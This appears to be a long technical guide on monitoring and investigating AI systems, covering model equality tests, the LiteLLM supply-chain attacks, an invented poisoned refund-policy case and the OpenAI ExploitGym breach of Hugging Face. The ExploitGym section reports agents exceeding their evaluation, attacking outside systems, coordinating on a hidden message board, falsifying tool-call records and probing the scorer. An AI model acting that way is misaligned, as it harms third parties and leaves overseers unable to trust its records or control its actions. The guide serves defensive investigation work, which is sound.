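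Fixed test prompts can reveal some of these changes. Each day, the retailer sends the provider the same 25 questions about refunds and compares the answers with stored ones. Exact comparison produces many false alarms, because models usually choose words partly at random. Even with the randomness set to zero, small numerical differences between servers can change a word, and every word after it may differ too. A grader could check whether each answer is correct, but would miss a change that affects style or length before it affects correctness.

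The operator can instead use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of answers plausibly came from the same distribution. The operator collects several answers to each prompt on both occasions and uses the variation within each set to judge the difference between the sets.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this approach for customers who can see only a model's text. For each prompt in the test, *P* is the distribution of a reference model's answers and *Q* is the distribution of the provider's answers. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q* for every prompt.

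The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It requires a kernel *k*, which is a score for how similar two answers are. For one prompt,

*MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]*

Here *E* is an average, *y* and *y′* are independent answers from the reference, and *z* and *z′* are independent answers from the provider. If the distributions are the same, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the result is zero. The full statistic averages this result over the prompts.

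Suppose the retailer's prompt asks whether it refunds opened headphones, and the kernel scores a pair of answers 1 if they start with the same word and 0 otherwise. Among the stored answers, 90% begin with "No" and 10% with "Yes". Among today's answers, 60% begin with "No" and 40% with "Yes".

- Two stored answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- Two of today's answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
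- A stored answer and one of today's match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. With only a few answers, chance could produce a value this large. The retailer can check this by mixing the two sets, dividing them at random many times, and recalculating the MMD each time. If only 1% of the random divisions give an MMD of 0.18 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

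The kernel that Gao and colleagues favour counts the positions at which two answers have the same character, so it can miss differences in how characters are combined. For example, if one model answers "ab" or "ba" with equal probability and another answers "aa" or "bb" with equal probability, each letter is equally common at each position for both models. The MMD is therefore zero, although the models never give the same answer. A kernel that scores only identical answers would detect this difference, but long answers seldom repeat exactly, so that kernel needs far more samples to be useful.

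Gao and colleagues tested the method on models that had been compressed, watermarked or trained further. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the character kernel had a median power of 77.4%, where power is the probability of detecting a real difference. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers from a different distribution than the weights Meta had released. Compression or a software setting can cause such a difference, and it doesn't establish that the answers were worse or that a provider meant to mislead anyone. The services may also have changed in the two years since the test.

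The Llama audit was possible because anyone can download the reference weights. The retailer's hosted model is closed, so the retailer has to test against answers it stored while its auditors were satisfied with the assistant. The test can detect that the model has changed since then, but it can't show whether the provider was serving the advertised model when the answers were stored.

With 25 prompts and 10 answers each, a daily test needs 250 calls, which is few for a system that handles 20,000 conversations a day. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would raise about 18 false alarms a year. A level of 0.1% would reduce that to about one every three years, but the test would miss some smaller changes.

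The test is weak against faults that affect few requests. If 0.8% of requests went to a faulty server, as at the start of Anthropic's routing fault, only about two of the 250 answers would come from it. Slice tests on real outcomes detect such faults better, if the operator has an attribute to slice by. A dishonest provider could also recognise 25 prompts that arrive every day and send them to a better model. Drawing new prompts from ordinary traffic makes this harder, but the retailer then has no stored answers for them.

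### Later tests and their costs

Newer methods use fewer answers from the provider but require more work by the operator. *DiFR* (2025) describes the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025. For each prompt, the operator takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from its own copy of the model, then uses the copy's word probabilities to score how surprising each answer is. If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. If the provider's answers usually rank near one end, that suggests it runs a different model.

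*DiFR* proposes a test that uses the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. If the provider and the operator run the same model with the same seed, their outputs should match almost word for word, with only small numerical differences between the runs. Changes are therefore unlikely to go undetected. In the experiments, about 300 tokens of output were enough to detect a heavily compressed model almost perfectly.

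| Test | Answers from the provider | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 10 per prompt | Reference answers, which can be stored ones |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | 1 per prompt | A copy of the model, its word probabilities and about 100 answers per prompt |
| *DiFR* | Ordinary output | A trusted copy of the model, and the provider's seed and sampling method |

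For a closed model, only the first of these is practical, since the retailer can't obtain a copy. An operator that rents an open model from a cloud provider can use any of them, and a large customer could ask the provider to disclose its seeds. The cost of running a copy depends mainly on the model's size. A weekly check of a large model may need rented processors for an hour or two, while a small model can run on a machine the operator already owns.

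### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies two malicious versions of LiteLLM that attackers published on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, on 24 March 2026. In version 1.82.7, the attackers added code to the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 also contained a new file, "litellm_init.pth", which ran whenever Python started on the machine, even in a program that never used LiteLLM.

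The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys, encrypted them, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address unrelated to the company. On machines in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs together, it also tried to read the whole cluster's secrets and install itself on every machine. LiteLLM believes the attackers obtained its publishing credentials through Trivy, which it used in its build process.

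Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI received the upload and imposed the quarantine. An operator who checked only the first 40 minutes could have missed most of its affected builds. LiteLLM itself advised checking anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00.

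PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 225,000 to 300,000 over the period of those downloads, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was latest. The estimate assumes ordinary traffic that morning. One automated build system can download a package many times, so the number of affected organisations was much smaller than the number of downloads.

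An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, discovered the attack through a bug in the malicious code. A plug-in for the programming tool Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. Each time Python started, the malicious file started another copy of Python, which did the same, until the machine crashed. The engineer traced the crash with Claude Code's help, and a fresh download in an isolated environment confirmed that the package on PyPI contained the file (Willison, 2026). PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. The project owner's account closed the public report on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam, so anyone relying on the project's page for warnings could easily have been misled.

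A better-written attack might have lasted longer. Several kinds of telemetry would have revealed this one without a crash:

| Record | What it would have contained |
|---|---|
| Package inventory | LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, with hashes that no earlier build had used |
| Comparison with the source code | No release on GitHub to match version 1.82.8 |
| New files | "litellm_init.pth" among the Python libraries |
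| Processes | Python starting further copies of itself |
| Outgoing connections | Traffic to models.litellm.cloud |
| Cloud audit log | A request to list all stored secrets, then requests to read them |
| Kubernetes audit log | Reads of secrets across the cluster; new privileged programs |

StepSecurity, a company that protects software builds, documented the requests to cloud and Kubernetes secret stores. The log of outgoing connections is probably the most useful for detecting such an attack quickly. A person reading it might have accepted an address containing "litellm", but a program checking the address against an approved list would not have. The cloud audit log is better for finding out what the attackers took. Datadog Security Labs advised affected organisations to investigate outgoing traffic and Kubernetes activity as well as the package itself, since removing the package doesn't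 cancel stolen credentials.

The refund assistant's usual indicators and the payment ledger would have stayed normal throughout, because LiteLLM kept passing requests to models while the malicious code ran alongside it.

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a stolen archive of 433,909 files and connected it to 2,488 corporate domains. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM hack* (2026) attributes the whole archive to the 40 minutes when the malicious LiteLLM was on PyPI. SOCRadar (2026) disputes that timeline and says the collection began five days earlier, with the compromise of Trivy. If SOCRadar is right, some organisations in the archive lost their credentials without installing the malicious LiteLLM, and would have wrongly concluded they were safe if they had only searched their inventories for it.

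### A signed malicious release in October

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company built releases from a private repository, signed its container images (packaged, ready-to-run copies of the software), and restricted publishing to one account tied to an office laptop. But on 21 October, attackers used the company's own process to build, sign and publish another malicious version, 1.107.0. The company had temporarily given two engineers wider release rights that week.

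The official source code for that version was clean, but the attackers had directed the build to a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the container image's build records contained the false name. The update would have passed a check of its signature alone, but a program that compared the source address with the expected one would have stopped it. Operators should therefore record where a package was built from as well as who signed it.

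The company first said that attackers had probably used a recently patched vulnerability in an internal service, but it later corrected this. According to GitGuardian's summary of the final analysis, an employee had accidentally published an administrative key for the service in May. The team deleted the file within about three hours but never cancelled the key, and the attackers used it on 10 October, eleven days before the release.

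Several security companies noticed the malicious version of LiteLLM within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Container images with general tags such as "latest" included it until 14:20. An operator that installs updates automatically can therefore receive malicious code more than an hour after experts identify it.

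PyPI recommends two precautions that would have helped in both cases. A lock file records the exact hash of every package, so a new version can't enter a build until someone updates the file. A list of names and versions without hashes is not enough. A cooldown makes the installer ignore any version newer than, say, three days, and the two malicious versions from March and the one from October were all gone within hours. Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes, so operators need an exception for those. The March case came to light because somebody had installed the new version immediately, which a cooldown would have prevented.

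The October attack is another reason to store the inventory separately from the machines it describes. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, including when an engineer ran Python's own command for listing installed packages. An operator with a central inventory could find the affected machines without starting Python on them.

### Guidance on AI supply chains

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. Seven agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States joined it in a revised version the following March. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the areas the guidance covers as data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The March additions include advice to quarantine and test data before fully adopting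 it, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). The retailer could apply this by holding each edited policy passage for review before the nightly index build, which would have stopped the altered document.

The agencies let each organisation choose measures to suit its own risks, and tell security staff to consult more detailed technical frameworks. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the agencies point readers to CycloneDX for a bill of materials. The guidance is therefore most useful as a checklist of what to include in an inventory, and an engineer will need other documents to build one.

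The Coalition for Secure AI divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and separates the making of a model from its use in a product. For training data, it recommends a manifest that lists the origin and exact version of each source, a hash of its contents, and every change engineers made before training. It also recommends fixing each code package to a version with a verified hash, signing each saved copy of a model, and checking that signature before the next stage of training.

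Much of this work falls to the model's developer. A retailer that rents a hosted model can't produce a manifest of the model's training data, and the provider may refuse to share one. But the same four fields work well for the retailer's document index: each document's source, version and hash, and how software split or changed it before indexing.

### What a customer cannot see, and what a contract can require

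A customer of a hosted model sees the text, the model's name, the token counts and the response time. Most of the rest is inside the provider's service. A contract can give the customer access to some of it:

| Hidden from the customer | What a contract can require |
|---|---|
| Changes to software, hardware or compression under the same model name | Notice of planned changes; a configuration identifier with each answer |
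| Which servers handled a request | Routing records for a set period, available on request |
| Filters and instructions that the provider adds | A version number and notice of changes |
| The provider's own suppliers and packages | A current list; notice if one is compromised |
| Access by the provider's staff to the customer's data | A log of each access |
| Incidents that affected the customer's requests | A deadline for the first notice, even if the facts are incomplete |
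| Plans to retire a snapshot | Enough notice to test its replacement |

The configuration identifier is probably the most useful for an investigation, because the retailer could store it with each run and group runs by it. It also reveals little about the provider's design, so a provider has less reason to withhold it than details of its hardware. The retailer might still not get it, because small customers usually have to accept standard terms. Their realistic choice is between providers that already offer dated snapshots and prompt notices and those that don't.

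A provider can only give notice of problems it knows about. Anthropic took weeks to understand its routing fault, and a contract would not have made the diagnosis faster. The retailer should therefore keep running its own tests even if it negotiates good terms.

If the retailer ran an open model itself, it would have a hash of the weights and full records of the hardware and routing. It would also be responsible for faults that a provider's specialists would otherwise handle, and it would need more packages, any of which could be compromised, as LiteLLM was.

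Free open-source packages usually come with no contract, so nobody is obliged to warn the people who install them. Even someone who wants to warn them may not know whom to contact. Hudson Rock found many stolen records that had working passwords but no company name, email address or domain, so it could not tell the owners. An operator who can't be identified from the stolen records will learn of the theft only from its own inventory and logs, or when somebody uses the credentials.

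## Tracing a changed outcome back to its cause

The retailer now has traces, identity logs and change records, along with an alarm about 200 conversations that share a new passage. An investigator who starts with the change log will find four changes from the same day and could easily blame the wrong one. Working in a fixed order makes that less likely:

1. Confirm that the outcome really changed.
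2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Limit further harm.
4. Find the affected runs.
5. List the possible causes.
6. Look for evidence that separates them.
7. Test the likeliest cause by replay, which means running recorded inputs again under a chosen configuration.
8. Search for other effects of the same cause.

Some steps can overlap or happen in a different order. For example, if an assistant is sending customers' data to strangers, someone should stop it before anyone checks the figures.

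### Confirming the change and limiting the harm

An apparent rise in refunds may come from a fault in the measurement. For example, the payment provider might have reported the previous evening's payments late, or someone might have changed when the ledger's day ends. The retailer can check the ledger against the provider's statement. An auditor can then compare ten of the 60 refunds in the affected slice with the separate copy of the policy. If the alarm is right, about eight of the ten will be ineligible.

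Next, the retailer copies anything that might change during the investigation. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including the state of the database behind a document index, and documenting every containment action. The retailer copies index-212 first, because the nightly job will replace it at 02:00. It then copies the wiki's edit history, the live prompt and settings, and the sign-in and token-issue logs. It records a hash of each copy and who made it, and suspends deletion of the affected conversations.

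Microsoft's advice on responding to AI incidents is instead to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. The choice depends on how much harm a delay would do. The wrong refunds cost $2,000 a day, so spending ten minutes copying the index first costs about $14. If each minute exposed another customer's records, the retailer should stop the assistant immediately and then copy what remains.

Switching off the refund assistant would hold up about 1,000 proper refunds a day to prevent 50 wrong ones. Restoring the old passage would affect far fewer customers. The retailer should also suspend the account that made the edit and cancel its tokens, or someone could make the edit again. It should leave the new prompt and package in place for now, since nothing yet suggests that either is harmful. If engineers reversed all the changes at once, the refund rate would return to normal, but they wouldn't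 know which change had caused the problem.

### Separating the rival causes

The retailer should treat the 200 conversations that received the altered passage as the affected runs, since the refund rate in the others stayed normal. Selecting runs by time period would include too many unaffected ones. The investigator should also include later traces from the same conversations, in case a customer received the altered policy one day and the payment the next.

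Before searching further, the investigator writes down what the records should show if each possible cause were the real one. Otherwise, almost any unusual entry can seem to support a favourite theory.

| Possible cause | Evidence to expect | Evidence in the invented refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | An unapproved change by an unexpected principal; wrong refunds mainly in runs that used what it changed | An unapproved edit to the passage; all 50 extra refunds in runs that received it |
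| Faulty release | A rise that begins when the release takes effect, in runs that used the new version | A rise that began before the day's prompt and package releases |
| Provider change | A new model name or changed answers to fixed test prompts; effects across many passages | The same model snapshot all day; a normal refund rate with other passages |
| Shift in customers | More requests for refunds; mostly eligible orders; a similar rise in refunds by human staff | Mostly ineligible orders; no rise in refunds by staff |
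| Broken measurement | A mismatch between the ledger and the payment provider's statement, or duplicate entries | Matching totals; a different order behind each payment |

The most useful evidence is a case in which two possible causes would produce different results. Prompt 41 went live at 09:30 and the new package at 11:15. By 09:30, 40 conversations had received the altered passage and 12 of them had ended in a refund, compared with the usual two or so. Neither release could have caused those refunds. Later in the day, conversations with the new prompt and package but a different passage still had the usual 5% refund rate.

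The subject of the customers' questions doesn't explain the rise either, because conversations that received the previous version of the passage also ended in a refund about 5% of the time.

To tell an attack from an honest mistake, the investigator still has to find out who made the edit. An employee who misunderstood the policy and an intruder who wanted free headphones could write the same sentence, and the assistant would pay the same refunds.

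### From the ledger to the token

A join matches entries in different records that share a value, called a key. The following pseudocode finds the passage with the most unexpected refunds and then traces it to its source:

```
# Part 1: which passage do the extra refunds share?
paid = every ledger payment, matched to its run by payment_id
show payments in paid that have no matching run

for each passage p retrieved that day:
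    n = number of distinct conversations that received p
    r = number of distinct payments in paid from those conversations
    show p, n, r, extra = r - 0.05 * n
sort by extra, largest first

# Part 2: where did the top passage come from?
build = earliest index build that contains p
edit  = wiki edit that produced the hash of p
token = token-issue entry where token_id = edit.token_id
login = sign-in entry where session_id = token.session_id
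```

The top result of Part 1 is passage b81e...07, with 200 conversations, 60 payments and 50 extra refunds. Part 2 and the headphones trace then give a chain from one payment to one sign-in:

| Record | Entry | Key to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Payment ledger | pay-8817, $40.00, settled | Payment identifier |
| Trace 7c1f...e2 | Refund for opened headphones | Passage hash b81e...07 |
| Index build log | index-212, built at 02:00 | Passage hash and source page |
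| Wiki edit history | Edit by wiki-user-318 at 00:52 | Token identifier tok-3172 |
| Token-issue log | Token for wiki-user-318, issued at 00:50 | Session identifier |
| Sign-in log | Correct password at 00:49, from an address new to this account | None |

The token that authorised the edit is separate from the delegated token the assistant used for the payment. An investigator who followed only the payment token would find the customer and the assistant, who both behaved normally given the policy they had.

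The retailer calls the employee who owns wiki-user-318, and the employee denies making the edit. A stolen password is now the most likely explanation, but the logs record only an account and a network address. The employee could be lying, or a colleague could have used the account. The investigator should therefore report that someone with the account's password changed the policy, and look for more evidence, such as a phishing email or other sign-ins from the same address.

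### Errors in matching records

Some payments may have no run identifier. If nine of 1,050 were missing one, an ordinary join would drop them without a warning, and those nine could include payments that bypassed the application. The query above lists them separately. If the investigator matches any of them to a run by amount and time, the report should label those matches as probable.

Joins can also repeat the same payment across several rows. A run that retrieves three passages and makes two payments produces six rows, one for each combination. The query counts distinct payments and conversations to avoid counting any of them more than once.

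Clocks on different servers rarely agree exactly. If the wiki's clock were three minutes slow, the wiki would record the 00:52 edit as 00:49, before the server had issued the token that authorised it. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that someone had used a different token. Engineers can measure the difference between the two clocks by sending a test event that both systems record. Within a trace, the links between spans give the order of steps more reliably than the spans' timestamps do.

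The search window also has to allow for delays between a change and its effect. The first wrong refund could have come minutes after the 02:00 index build, but the edit was over an hour earlier. A search of the hour before the refund would find the scheduled build and miss the edit.

A wider time window includes more coincidental changes. The retailer's log contains four changes a day. If they happened at random times, the chance of at least one in the six hours before any given moment would be 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. So an investigator who looked back six hours from a fault unrelated to any of these changes would usually still find one to blame. As with identity signals, the investigator should check whether the affected runs used what changed. The evidence that the change caused the outcome is stronger still if the outcome returns to normal when someone reverses the change.

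### Replaying conversations when outputs vary

Replay can test whether the altered passage was enough to raise the refund rate, but it requires the full text of conversations. The retailer has the full text for only about 63 of the 200 affected runs, and these are a poor sample because it kept 60 of them for having ended in a refund. A better sample is the next 100 conversations that retrieve this part of the policy after the old wording is restored. There are about 200 such conversations a day, so the retailer can collect the sample in half a day by temporarily keeping the full text of each one.

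The investigator runs each of the 100 conversations with the old passage and again with the new one. Everything else stays the same, including the model snapshot, the prompt and the recorded results of order lookups. Microsoft recommends recording each component of a run's input with its source and whether the system trusted it. These records make it easier to rebuild the input exactly. A substitute for the payment tool records the model's requests without moving any money.

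In the invented case, the old passage produces 5 refunds and the new one 30:

| | Refund with new passage | No refund with new passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with old passage | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No refund with old passage | 26 | 69 | 95 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 73 conversations with the same result both times give no evidence that either passage leads to more refunds. The other 27 do. If the passage made no difference, a conversation whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 1 would be:

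*p = 2 × (27 + 1) / 2²⁷ ≈ 0.0000004*

There are 27 ways to get exactly 26 of the 27 changes in one direction and one way to get all 27. Doubling this total of 28 includes equally lopsided results in the opposite direction. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. Random variation is a very poor explanation for the difference. The estimated effect is 25 extra refunds per 100 conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 34.

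If the new passage had produced only 10 refunds, with seven conversations changing in one direction and two in the other, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the investigator would need to test more conversations. Running each existing conversation ten times would give a better estimate of how the assistant handles that conversation, but the 1,000 answers would still come from only 100 conversations.

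The investigator should also run the old passage a second time to see how much the results vary when nothing changes. If the second run produces 6 refunds instead of 5, with three conversations changing, then the 27 changes with the new passage are well beyond ordinary variation.

Two changes can also cause a problem together. For example, a prompt that tells the assistant to follow retrieved text exactly could make a false policy more harmful. The investigator can test this by repeating the comparison with prompt 40. If that gives 5 and 29 refunds, the prompt made little difference. Microsoft warns that harmful behaviour can emerge from a combination of factors, so an investigation may narrow down the factors without finding one defect that explains the behaviour.

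Replay has other limits. A recorded customer can't answer a new question, so if the assistant asks for a photo it didn't request the first time, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. The investigator can stop at the first decision to pay or refuse, or use a model to play the customer, though the simulation introduces new errors. Replay also can't reproduce a hosted model that the provider has retired, or a temporary fault on the provider's servers. In systems with several agents, the replay would have to reproduce what every agent did and in what order.

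Even a clear result applies only to the group as a whole. About ten of the original 60 refunds would have happened anyway, and auditors have to compare each order with the policy to find out which ones.

### Searching for other effects

Someone who can edit one policy page may have edited others. The retailer should compare index-212 with index-211 passage by passage, list everything wiki-user-318 changed, and search other accounts' sign-ins for the same network address.

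It should also look for other effects of the altered passage, such as false statements to customers who received no refund and wrong entries in the stock database. Human staff may have read the same wiki page.

Microsoft recommends monitoring the system under varied conditions for a sustained period after the repair, because one successful test is weak evidence when a model's answers vary. For the retailer, this means continuing to test the restored passage as its own slice and keeping the extra records until the results have stayed normal for several weeks.

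### How investigators traced the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the attack by correlating security signals and used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials involved, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model was responsible.

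OpenAI had received earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual traffic in its research network on 27 June. Responders traced the traffic to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal package server to leave messages for one another. On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the server unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

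In July, responders repaired the server but did not establish why agents were using it to communicate or what else they might do. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or its significance. A broader search for effects after 5 July might have changed the decision to resume.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity, and they began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. They also preserved files from an account on an outside storage service before removing them from public view. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them.

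Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Matching credentials alone could have meant that two attackers had stolen the same secrets. But Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its records. These identifiers were much stronger evidence of a connection than the similar dates.

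Attribution came nine days after Hugging Face's systems were first compromised, four days after the public disclosure, and one day after OpenAI's alert of 19 July. If OpenAI had deleted the outside files without copying them, it would have lost the evidence that prompted the decisive exchange.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in more detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

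| Record | What investigators established from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's action log | Sequence of the attack; credentials involved | Did not identify the model |
| OpenAI's alerts and server records | Connection between the activity and ExploitGym | Early alerts didn't lead anyone to stop the evaluation for good |
| Files from the outside account | Credentials that connected the two investigations | Matching credentials alone could have had another explanation |
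| Copy of the main message board | How agents shared work and joined the attack | Some messages were elsewhere; agents may have been able to edit entries before OpenAI made the copy |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs | Which agents wrote which messages; their actions and stated reasoning | Gaps, missing times and some false records |

Hugging Face later recovered more of the attackers' actions, about 17,600 in all, according to its technical timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

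METR checked how complete its transcripts were by taking 100 random messages and searching for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, although some of their transcripts had gaps. The retailer could likewise take 100 random payments and count how many it can match to a run.

The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool-call records that the agents had falsified. The cases METR found were obvious small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

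OpenAI, by contrast, reports that it observed attempts to manipulate these records but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors read. Both accounts could be accurate if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR received. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and neither report resolves the difference.

The agents' motive is also uncertain. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said they were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face, and Hugging Face later reached a similar conclusion. But METR found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR had the agents' messages and reasoning, which are better evidence than the targets alone, but its conclusion still depends on what the agents wrote about themselves. METR also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time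 early on 12 July.

OpenAI identifies several contributing factors, including impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Unsolved tasks may also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that longer work increased the chance of joining the board, so the figures alone can't separate the effects of difficulty and time.

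A replay with easier tasks or shorter limits could help identify the cause. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI replaced the software and instructions around a model with those it uses in production, and attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of over 100. This suggests that the test configuration mattered a great deal. But METR couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. This was a sensible way to limit harm, though it prevented outsiders from testing explanations of the model's behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

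### Using models to find faults in traces

Investigators can't read thousands of long traces, so many use a model to find the faulty step. In 2025, researchers published two tests of how well models do this.

TRAIL, a benchmark from the evaluation company Patronus AI, contains 148 traces of agents answering research questions or repairing software. Human experts marked 841 errors in these traces. The model being tested reads a trace and must report each error's location and type. The best model in the first tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

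Who&When, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, tests models on records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step only 14.2%.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved on this by having a model propose a hidden cause, suggest the smallest change that would fix it, and predict whether the task would then succeed. This method identified the correct step in 47.5% of Who&When's automatically generated cases, up from 16.7%, and in 29.3% of its hand-built cases, up from 12.1%. The model only predicts the correction's effect, so an investigator should still test the correction by replay where possible. These scores come from 2025 models and may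 greatly understate what current models can do.

The Hugging Face investigations are more recent but include no comparable score. Hugging Face reports that its analysis took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an incident.

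METR relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its investigation and used about $400,000 of computing credits. The model missed a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR believes it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help, but it expects that some errors remain.

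A model may be most useful for suggesting which steps to examine, while people check its claims against the original records. In the refund case, even a perfect reader of the headphones trace might find no error, because the assistant followed the policy it received.

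## Testing the telemetry before it is needed

The retailer could trace the wrong refunds because it had kept the passage's hash, the wiki's edit history and the sign-in log. An operator who discovers during an incident that one of these is missing can't record it retroactively. Two exercises can reveal such gaps earlier. In one, someone plants known changes and times how long staff take to detect them. In the other, an investigator reconstructs a past run from its records alone. The operator should set a passing standard beforehand and repeat both exercises after major changes, since an upgrade that renames an attribute can stop an alert from firing without anyone noticing.

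### Planting known changes

The organiser should come from outside the team that handles the alerts. For each change, the organiser writes down when it takes effect, which outcome it should alter and which records should show it. Staff on duty don't know the date. The organiser then notes when an alarm fires, when someone reads it and when that person correctly identifies the affected outcome. If the alarm fires promptly but nobody reads it for days, a better statistical test won't shorten the delay.

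Most changes belong in a test copy of the system with a substitute payment tool. A few are safe in a small share of live traffic:

| Planted change | Where | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A policy passage that allows refunds on opened goods | Test copy | Refund rate for that passage |
| An instruction to refuse some eligible customers | Test copy | Fall in refunds; sample of refusals |
| A different model behind the same requested name | Test copy | Name of the model that answered |
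| An extra space in a policy passage | Live | New hash with no approved edit |
| Missing run records for staff test accounts | Live | Gap in the record numbers |
| A connection to an unapproved address that the retailer owns | Live | Gateway log |

The test copy needs a realistic volume of traffic, or the test will make a good alert look poor. In production, the altered policy affects 200 conversations a day and produces about 60 refunds, well above the slice test's alarm threshold of 26. A copy with a tenth of the traffic would have 20 affected conversations and about six refunds. With the same limit on false alarms, the threshold for 20 conversations is eight refunds, and the copy would reach it on only about 23% of days.

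Software can help plant the faults. *AgentCheck* (2026) presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses. The program in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) labels each affected span as a planted fault, so that nobody mistakes it for a real one. The organiser has to hide these labels from the alerting system and the investigators during the exercise.

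The organiser also has to check that each change took effect, and should include some periods with no change. If unrelated alarms occur on 5% of days, then on average one of 20 planted changes would coincide with one. An alarm should therefore count as a detection only if it leads staff to the affected runs.

An exercise can also show that the design can't meet a target. The retailer wants to detect changes within a day, but ledger entries arrive the day after a payment. The retailer can instead run the slice test on payments that the payment tool has accepted, which are known within seconds, and check the result against the ledger the next day.

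### What 14 out of 20 can prove

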